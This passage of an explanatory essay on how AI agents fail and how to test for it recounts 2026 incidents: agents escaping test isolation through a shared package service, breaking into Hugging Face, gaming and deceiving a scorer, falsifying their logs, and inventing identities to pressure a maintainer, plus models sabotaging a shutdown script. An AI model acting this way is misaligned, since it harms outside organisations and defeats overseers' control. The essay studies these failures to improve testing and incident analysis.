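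The claim about model size has held up least well. According to the critique, most of the experiments show either no change or more consistent errors in larger models. The researcher replied that two of the three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two were the artificial optimiser and a small survey in which 11 people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence or coherence. The third setting, which tested real language models, gave mixed results.

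Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, then found a problem in the arithmetic. They ran invented sets of nine answers through the original scoring code for multiple-choice questions:

| Right answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |

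A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible error-incoherence score, above a model that picks evenly among the options. The code compares each answer with the model's most common one, so when the most common answer is right, every mistake counts as variance. As models improve, their most common answer is right more often, so error-incoherence tends to rise even if they change their answers less. The coding measure has a milder form of the same property, since it equals the pass rate on each test.

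Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures to the original data, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models were more consistent overall, which fits the everyday meaning of "coherent", even though a bigger share of their remaining errors was inconsistent.

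This objection applies less to the finding about length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, which should have lowered error-incoherence, but it rose. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation, that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one can, whatever model does the reasoning. The inconsistency would then be a property of the questions. This weakens any conclusion about how long reasoning affects a model, but matters less for predicting how models will fail on long tasks.

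Graham and colleagues ran their own test on newer models, asking 175 questions 20 times each. They chose questions where a contradiction would be hard to excuse, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another AI model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 standard models, which included Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, gave an average of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete agreement. A model fine-tuned on insecure code, the usual example of emergent misalignment, averaged about 2.4. The questions were short and the models used no tools, so the result doesn't show how consistent an agent would be over hundreds of actions.

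Unclear instructions can also make a model appear to pursue a wrong goal. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a series of problems. The resistance, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

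### How agents fail at ordinary tasks

Repeated attempts show whether failures are consistent, but someone has to read what the agents did to find out whether the failures are simple. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of AI agents that divide up a task, for example with one agent writing a program and another checking it. Experts read about 150 records of such teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. An AI model then used these categories to classify failures in more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

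| Kind of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already done | 16% |
| Acting differently from its own stated reasoning | 13% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12% |
| Disregarding the task's instructions | 12% |
| Checking the result wrongly | 9% |
| Checking too little or not at all | 8% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7% |
| Not asking for clarification | 7% |
| Stopping too early | 6% |
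| Losing the conversation history | 3% |
| Four other kinds | 6% |

Repeated steps, missed stopping points, early stops and lost history make up about 37% of the failures, and disregarded instructions bring the total to nearly half. None of the 14 categories describes an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The experts derived the categories from the records and could have added one for this if they had seen it, so its absence is some evidence that the agents didn't do it. But the agents used models that are now old, and the test problems gave them little opportunity to pursue such a goal.

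Roig (2025) found a similar pattern in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, which examined 900 runs by three models. The agents worked with files, text, spreadsheets and databases. They often acted before checking the facts, got distracted by irrelevant material, or failed when the workload became heavy. They also replaced missing items with plausible substitutes. For example, an agent that can't find the customer named in a request might pick one with a similar name, then carry out every later step correctly on the wrong account.

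*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes three kinds of failure that might make up high error-incoherence. An agent can lose track of information it had, never look for information it needs, or have the information but weigh it wrongly. The post proposes to test for lost information by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision, and for failure to look by explicitly giving the agent a chance to ask. Errors that persist in both tests would point to wrong values. The post predicts that lost information is the main cause in long tasks, but offers no data.

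The counts by Cemri and colleagues give that prediction little support so far. Losing the conversation history accounted for only 3% of the failures, while poor checking and failing to ask questions together accounted for 24%. But some of the disregarded instructions may have been forgotten, and many of the tasks were short, which gave agents less to forget.

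## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing failed in a far more organised way than the agents in studies of ordinary tasks. Without being told to, they got past the isolation of their test environment and spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is closer to the example of the robot arm that steals a car than any recorded failure of a database, robot or vehicle.

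### How the agents got the opportunity

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task names one weakness in a piece of software, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. Some of this gap is expected, because an agent that solves its task has no reason to ask for help.

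The agents were supposed to work alone. But their isolated computers all got software packages from one internal service, and agents found they could leave notes for each other there.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several warnings the company had. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get round its restrictions and, in doing so, left a file on the shared service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

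On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weakness it had found and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to erase the messages, and the leaders of the response did not know how significant they were. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.

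OpenAI also ran these tests without the monitors it uses elsewhere to read its agents' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Each of these lapses could have occurred in the Amazon or Cloudflare outages. Test questions with no answer, a service that everyone shares, and an alert sent to people who don't know its context are all common engineering problems.

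### What they did with it

Three outside researchers studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

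Within hours of setting up the board, agents found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they got each flag, so much of their work from then on went into fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

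OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have handed in their flags at the start and received full marks, so the whole campaign did nothing for their scores. Hundreds of agents did days of competent but unnecessary work because of one false assumption, much as the reversed sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment left the model's ability intact but directed it towards the wrong result.

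The assumption doesn't explain why the agents were willing to cheat. OpenAI traces that partly to training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or grading code, and the training rewarded them for it. This is reward hacking, scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

### How shared notes joined the steps together

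The agent that started the main board had worked for hours before concluding that its task was impossible, and in its first message it asked for ideas. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget appeared on the board, and the first agent sent it its notes. The second agent noted in its reasoning that the first had already inspected some of the code, so it could skip that work. It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to the second agent.

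Isolated agents must each complete every step of an attack, but when agents share a board, a step that one completes is done for all of them. Suppose an attack takes three steps and a single agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing each one. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them completes all three is about 1 in 830,000. If they share every success, the chance that at least one agent completes a given step is 70%, and the chance that the group completes all three is 34%.

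Those numbers are invented, but the attack followed the same pattern. About 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read private data on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose quickly to more than 90%. That early success changed what hundreds of other agents did next, whereas one worn gearbox can't change how hundreds of others behave.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Other agents recruited those with little budget left to do this, sometimes under considerable pressure. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several goals that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

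At least 20% of the agents studied also showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% managed it somewhere in their records, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. Whenever agents stated a motive in their reasoning, it was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

### Disorder and wasted effort

The group was badly run. Agents duplicated each other's work, ignored requests to pause and blocked shared channels. Impersonation became enough of a problem that they developed a way to sign their messages. The agent that handed out many assignments sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ones in its own task. They found none, and it seems to have stopped pursuing the idea.

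The agents also behaved differently from one another. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because nobody had authorised it to touch an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The attack faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. It realized three days later that its own agents were responsible.

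Error-incoherence would be a poor guide to an event like this. It compares separate attempts at the same task, and these agents varied greatly in how they reasoned and whether they joined in. But the plan was on the message board, so it persisted when any one agent refused, got confused or was shut down.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs, or about one run in 23,500.

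The instructions in these tests described a simulation with no internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

In four of the runs, the fictional target company had the same name as a real company's website. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real one and broke into it with basic methods. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

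Another run comes closest to the long chain in the car-theft example. Claude Mythos 5 needed an account to publish harmful code through a public service. It tried several ways to meet the sign-up requirements, failed, backtracked and found another way. The code ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the code would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

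In the remaining run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real, and it stopped without being told to.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That interpretation fits most of what happened. One wrong judgement about the situation set off a competent routine, as in the Cruise collision. The interpretation fits the four Opus 4.7 runs less well, because correcting the judgement didn't stop the routine. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and was still arranging an outside review by METR at the time of its report.

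### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, left internet access open on purpose. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

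Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get harmful code into a public software project. The agent invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The approver refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. In a separate case, an agent posted public offers to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

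Some of AISI's instructions were wrong and led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That doesn't explain every case, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they could have completed the task as intended, a point Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also stresses. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed the people they deceived were part of a fictional test.

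| | Hugging Face incident | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Tens of thousands | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs that acted against outsiders | About 700 | 6 | 10 |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round it | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Obstacle to the intended solution | Many tasks had none | Trouble reaching the simulated target in five of the six runs | Wrong instructions in some runs |

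The share of runs that went wrong was nearly 2,000 times as high at AISI as at Anthropic. The models, the tasks and what the reviewers were looking for all differed, so neither figure is a general rate for AI agents. The counts also depend on the unit chosen. AISI's result could be counted as 19 actions, ten runs or a handful of connected episodes, and the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of one event.

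### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a broader collection, shows that agents also misbehave outside long campaigns. It covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception, and found both in 25 cases. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

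These scores don't measure how many steps an agent took, so they can't separate simple shortcuts from sustained plans. The 19 cases without both elements may include some long ones, and a deceptive act can be as short as one false sentence in a progress report.

The selection also favours striking cases. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but included only the 18 incidents that looked most interesting. Another 21 came from documents Anthropic publishes about its models, perhaps only because Anthropic describes its incidents in more detail than other companies do.

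OpenAI offers some evidence about the cases that collections like this leave out. It says that most reward hacks are simple, such as finding the answer on a public website, though the ones it sees have become more complex. If so, short and simple misbehaviour is still the most common kind even among agents that cheat, but nobody has published a count that would confirm this.

### What the evidence can't settle

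All three sets of runs were hacking tests, so they are poor evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. The agents had been told to break into something before anything went wrong, and the developers or testers had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure in the ExploitGym test, and found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so it has an interest in that result, but even a much smaller reduction would make the July numbers useless for forecasting ordinary use.

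METR believes that most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents happened in real use rather than in tests. Without the number of tasks agents completed over the same period, we can't tell how often such incidents occur. The rate would be 10,000 times higher if agents had completed a million tasks than if they had completed ten billion.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. They spent six days on site and could not run the research model themselves. Their remit did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their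 conclusions except what they point out in the text.

One of these limits makes it harder to judge how organised the attack was. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They caught it making errors and warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The main facts don't depend on those summaries alone, since the messages survive and the break-in was real. Finer claims, such as how far one agent directed the others, are less certain.

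### Ordinary lapses or a new kind of failure?

One can read all of these events as a chain of engineering lapses. OpenAI set tasks that had no solution and let a run continue after an alert. Anthropic and its partner each misunderstood what the other had set up. AISI wrote faulty instructions and had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. On this reading, the agents kept trying because their training had taught them to, and a few ordinary precautions would have prevented the damage.

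Cotra was more pessimistic in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the Hugging Face incident a major warning shot that might be the last one. A reader replied that the explanation may be simpler, because communicating with others, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help a system that is trying very hard to complete a task, even if it has no other motive.

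*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a response on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic. It also criticises the technical report for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning, though OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes that reasoning at length and uses the phrase "warning shot". *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy institute, places the incidents at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 4, citing deception, manipulation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

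The lapses gave the agents their opportunity but don't explain how the agents used it. An ordinary program given an impossible task runs until it reaches its time limit. Comparable lapses at Amazon and Cloudflare led to nothing as organised as the agents' behaviour. Even if a few easy precautions would have prevented the damage, that doesn't make this behaviour simple.

The case for a new kind of failure doesn't depend on a hidden motive either. Reward hacking is at least a decade old, and OpenAI recalls a boat-racing program that kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the course. That program repeated one trick, whereas the agents of 2026 divided up the work, built on each other's results and kept going for days. For software like this, the usual argument from probability no longer rules out the stolen car, although most failures may still be small.

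It is still unclear how much of the behaviour came from the test conditions and how much from the model's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in such incidents, recreate similar situations and examine the training data. That hasn't been possible so far for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI stopped all use of it on 25 July and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

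## How should testing effort be divided between simple and complex failures?

A tester can look for simple failures by breaking one thing at a time and watching what the system does. Complex failures that arise from long sequences of events need other methods, because there are far too many sequences to try one by one. Both kinds of testing compete for the same engineers and budget.

### Breaking things on purpose

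Programs seldom run their error-handling code in normal use, so mistakes in it can stay hidden for years. Yuan and colleagues found that such mistakes caused 92% of catastrophic failures in distributed systems. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, say that many engineers who heard this figure were surprised it wasn't higher.

Fault injection tests this code directly. Testers cause a fault, such as a dead machine or a stalled disk, and check whether the system recovers. Amazon ran 733 of these experiments to prepare its online shop for the 2024 Prime Day sale. The same method works on robots. A tester can freeze the warehouse robot's position reading while its wheels turn and see within a minute whether the robot halts.

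An experiment like this helps only if the testers know what the system should have done. Brooker and Desai recommend comparing the system's behaviour during and after the fault with a precise specification, which catches many more bugs than looking for error messages in the logs.

### Covering arrays

Some failures occur only when two or three settings have particular values. NIST (2019) uses the example in its training slides of a program with ten effects that a user can switch on or off. Testing every combination of the ten takes 2^10, or 1,024, tests. By the interaction rule, covering every combination of three settings should catch nearly all the failures.

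There are 120 ways to choose three settings out of ten, and each trio has eight on/off patterns, which makes 960 patterns to cover. Each test fixes all ten settings, so it covers one pattern per trio, and at least eight tests are needed. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* prints a set of 13 tests, called a covering array, that covers all 960 patterns. Thirteen random tests would miss about 18% of the patterns on average, because each pattern has a 7 in 8 chance of being absent from any one test, and (7/8)^13 is about 0.18.

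The advantage grows with the size of the program. According to NIST, the number of tests needed to cover all combinations of t settings is proportional to

v^t × log n

where n is the number of settings and v is the number of values each can take. Going from ten settings to 100 only doubles the number of tests, while the number of full combinations rises from 1,024 to more than a million trillion trillion. Extra values cost more. With t at 3, going from two values per setting to four multiplies the number of tests by eight, so NIST advises testers to keep to fewer than about ten values.

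*Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports on eight pilot projects that used combinatorial testing at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Testing cost about 20% less and covered 20% to 50% more. Better coverage does not necessarily mean fewer failures in use. NIST, which develops the method, was a partner in the study.

The 13 tests can't cover all 16 combinations of any four settings, so they may miss a bug that occurs only with one particular combination of four. They also fix every setting at the start of a run, so they may miss a bug that depends on the order of later events.

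### Checking every state of a design

Model checking looks for failures that depend on the order of events. Engineers write a short, exact description of a design, including events that may disturb it, such as crashes, restarts and lost messages. They also state a rule that must always hold, for example that the system never loses saved data. A program then checks every state the described system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks the rule.

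*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how this worked for DynamoDB, the database at the centre of the October 2025 outage. The engineer responsible for the code that copies data between its machines had already run long stress tests, tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+, a language for describing designs, and wrote a description in a couple of weeks.

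The model checker, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose data if certain failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it, and the engineer was convinced that more reviews and tests would not have found it. Newcombe and colleagues add that the bug could not be dismissed as improbable, because Amazon had seen combinations of events at least as complicated.

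If two events are possible at every step, a random test follows one particular 35-step path about once in 34 billion attempts. A model checker has less to search because many paths lead to the same state, and it needs to explore each state only once. For example, five machines that can each be up or down have only 32 combined states, however many crashes and restarts came before.

Another Amazon team had a bug that surfaced only after months of testing. Once an engineer had described the design, the model checker found the bug in seconds. It then found that the fix, which the team had already reviewed, still allowed the same problem to occur in a different way.

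Programmers can still make mistakes when they write code from a checked design. Newcombe and colleagues also knew of no practical way to predict overloads that sustain themselves through retries, the kind of failure that prolonged the 2025 outage. Brooker and Desai say that Amazon now studies these overloads with simulations, but that the tools are at an early stage. Amazon also runs code in simulators that control the timing and order of every message, so engineers can reproduce a transient bug that would disappear on real machines.

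### Searching a simulator for a crash

A truck in traffic has far too many possible states for a model checker to cover. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a learning program to choose the disturbances in a simulator. The program gets a higher score when a run ends in a crash or a near miss, and when its disturbances are likely, so it gradually learns plausible ways to make the system fail.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried this on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway, and the truck received slightly wrong position data for that vehicle. With random errors, 2,000 runs produced no collisions. Once trained to choose the errors, adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs.

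The search was trying to cause crashes and mostly repeated one pattern of errors, so that percentage is not a crash rate. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and required more likely errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They based the size of the errors on a safety requirement rather than measurements of a real sensor, so the study can't be used to estimate how often such collisions would happen on the road.

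*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used an earlier version of the method on a prototype system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. Most of the near-collisions it found had several causes, such as a turn, a change of height and a pilot's delay in responding. In some cases with three aircraft, no part had failed. The system coordinates each pair of aircraft separately, deciding which climbs and which descends. In rare cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three stayed at about the same height.

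### When every part works as designed

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for unsafe interactions of this kind. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the people. For each control action, they then ask whether it would be dangerous for the action to be missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short (*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025). Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

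For the Cruise car, one control action is the command to pull over. This command is dangerous when somebody is under the car, so the analyst would ask what could make the software give it then. One possible cause is a misclassified collision, which an analyst can identify without assuming that any component breaks.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a type of AI tool that helps engineers with safety analysis. The controllers in this system include a language model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call. The analysis found hazards such as a model request that is never logged and a report emailed with unresolved errors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the more general rule that safeguards must always match the actual abilities and autonomy of the model in use. OpenAI's July tests would have failed a check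 against that rule because they ran without the company's usual monitors.

Mylius (2025) found in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. It is also laborious. A small system with five components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). STPA doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, so the team still has to decide which to test.

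### How many clean trials are enough?

A simpler approach is to run the system many times and trust it if nothing goes wrong. This works for frequent failures. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence. For small p, it is about

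3/n

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The figures in the top three rows are from *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses the same rule to plan tests of the damage AI agents do, and calls for a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. If one failure occurs in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 30,000 trials rules out only rates above about 1 in 6,300.

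By this rule, the truck's 2,000 clean runs rule out only collision rates above about 1 in 670. A service that handles a million tasks a day could pass 30,000 trials without a failure and still fail up to 100 times a day. To show by observation alone that it fails less than once a year, its owners would need about three years of full operation without a failure.

Testers can sometimes save trials by starting partway through a sequence. Suppose an agent can damage a payment system only after finding a password, which happens in 30 of 3,000 runs. The testers save the state of those 30 runs and restart from them 300 times without seeing any damage. The chance of the whole sequence is at most roughly 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, and the test took 3,300 runs instead of the 30,000 full runs needed for the same bound. But this holds only if no other route leads to the payment system and the saved states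 are typical. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds for tasks with several steps and warns that they depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

### Shared conditions and shared messages

The 3/n rule requires independent trials. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 tasks, each repeated 100 times, and the agent either always fails at a given task or never does. The repetitions then add no information, so the testers have only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1 in 100.

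Most cases fall in between. If m is the number of repetitions per task and ρ is the correlation between their results, a standard correction from survey research gives the effective number of trials as roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 trials are worth about 2,750, and the bound is about 1 in 920.

Published results rarely allow this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed between five and 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. None of these numbers can simply be used as n. A reported 0% without the number of trials gives no bound.

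Communication between agents is a bigger problem. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's success changed what hundreds of others did, so the 1,200 agents on the message board were closer to one trial than to 1,200. A test of 30,000 agents in groups of that size has only 25 groups. If none of the 25 causes harm, the 95% upper bound on the share of groups that would cause harm is about 11%. Testing the agents separately would give no bound on how often groups cause harm.

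### Tests for agents and robots

With a budget of 3,000 runs, testers can give an agent 3,000 different tasks or repeat 100 tasks 30 times each. Different tasks are usually better for discovering failures, because some failures depend on the task and others on chance, and a varied set can reveal both. Repetition is more useful after a failure has been found, to learn whether it happens every time or once in 50 attempts.

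Some of the test tasks should be impossible. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed in the July incident were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, and a test in which every task has a solution can't show what an agent does when it is stuck. The agent should say plainly that the task can't be done within the rules. An impossible task for a robot might involve a locked door or a missing shelf.

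Tests also have to resemble the scale of real use. Simulating a fleet of robotaxis in a city where every traffic light fails at once would probably have exposed the queue for remote help that formed in San Francisco. Agents that will share files in use should also share them in the test. Before the test, engineers should try to break the test environment's isolation, as they inject faults into a backup system before relying on it.

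Testers can use the number of new kinds of failure to help decide when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen in any earlier session. Testers can check the limit after every session and stop when it is low enough. The paper tries the method on random samples from 4,961 recorded coding sessions. Conditions are less favorable in real use, because users bring new tasks that may not resemble the recorded ones.

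### Incident reports that keep the chain of events

Failures that escape testing can improve the next round of tests if someone records them in enough detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of two accidents involving the same automated vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database that records only the harm and a broad technical cause might list them as the same event, although they need different repairs.

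Ezell and colleagues look for causes in three places. Some are in the system itself, such as its training data or standing instructions. Others come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a tool that doesn't respond or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. The rest are errors during the task, when the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a bad choice or carries out a good choice badly.

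To tell these apart, investigators need the agent's instructions, everything its tools returned, its written reasoning and its actions, all timestamped. They also need the exact version of the model, and may have to rerun it under the same conditions. Public databases rely mostly on news stories and voluntary reports, which leave out nearly all of this. Ezell and colleagues suggest that public reports can omit private details as long as developers keep the full logs for investigators. They also caution that an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its actions.

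A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers to report both the root cause of a serious incident and the "chain of events" behind it. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Nancy Leveson's book, argues that a disaster never has a single root cause. The number of causes depends on how far back an investigator looks, so a dated sequence of events is more useful than a count. Unlike a list of causes, the sequence also lets readers judge whether each action prepared the next.

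### When to switch from simple faults to rare ones

Good evidence supports testing for simple faults first. They take little effort to find, and they contribute to many of the worst failures as well as the small ones, as both the distributed systems and the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed.

The argument for reserving some effort for rare failures rests on expected loss, since one severe accident can cause more harm than thousands of small ones. The argument is stronger for heavily used systems, where even very rare events happen often. More than a decade ago, Amazon's storage service was already handling 1.1 million requests a second at peak times, a rate at which a one-in-a-billion event happens about every 15 minutes. The 35-step bug and the truck collisions also show that ordinary testing can miss serious failures that a directed search finds. However, this evidence consists mainly of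 successes reported by people who use or develop the methods, and none of these studies measured what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere.

Suppose a team's first week of simple tests removes faults that would cost $100,000 a year, and each further week removes half as much as the one before. Model checking would take three weeks and has a one in five chance of finding a design flaw that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. Each week of model checking then saves an expected $33,000 or so a year, so the team should switch to it after two weeks of simple tests. If the flaw's yearly chance of causing the loss is only 1 in 1,000, the team should switch after five weeks.

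In both cases the simple tests come first, and the disagreement is over when to switch to complex ones. That depends on the probability of the severe loss, which is the number the team knows least about. A team that waits for a reliable figure may never switch, because there will always be another small bug to fix. It therefore makes sense to set aside part of the budget for complex failures in advance, especially where the harm would be permanent. *R-BED* goes further and rejects the idea that a low expected loss can make an irreversible harm acceptable.

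The order in which engineers do the work can also differ from its order of priority. Model checking and STPA need only a design, so engineers can use them before there is any code to test, when a serious flaw is still easy to correct.

For software that pursues goals, the switch from simple to complex tests should probably come earlier. Such software can search for and find combinations of steps that extra simple tests would do little to reveal, but a long run on an impossible task might reveal them.
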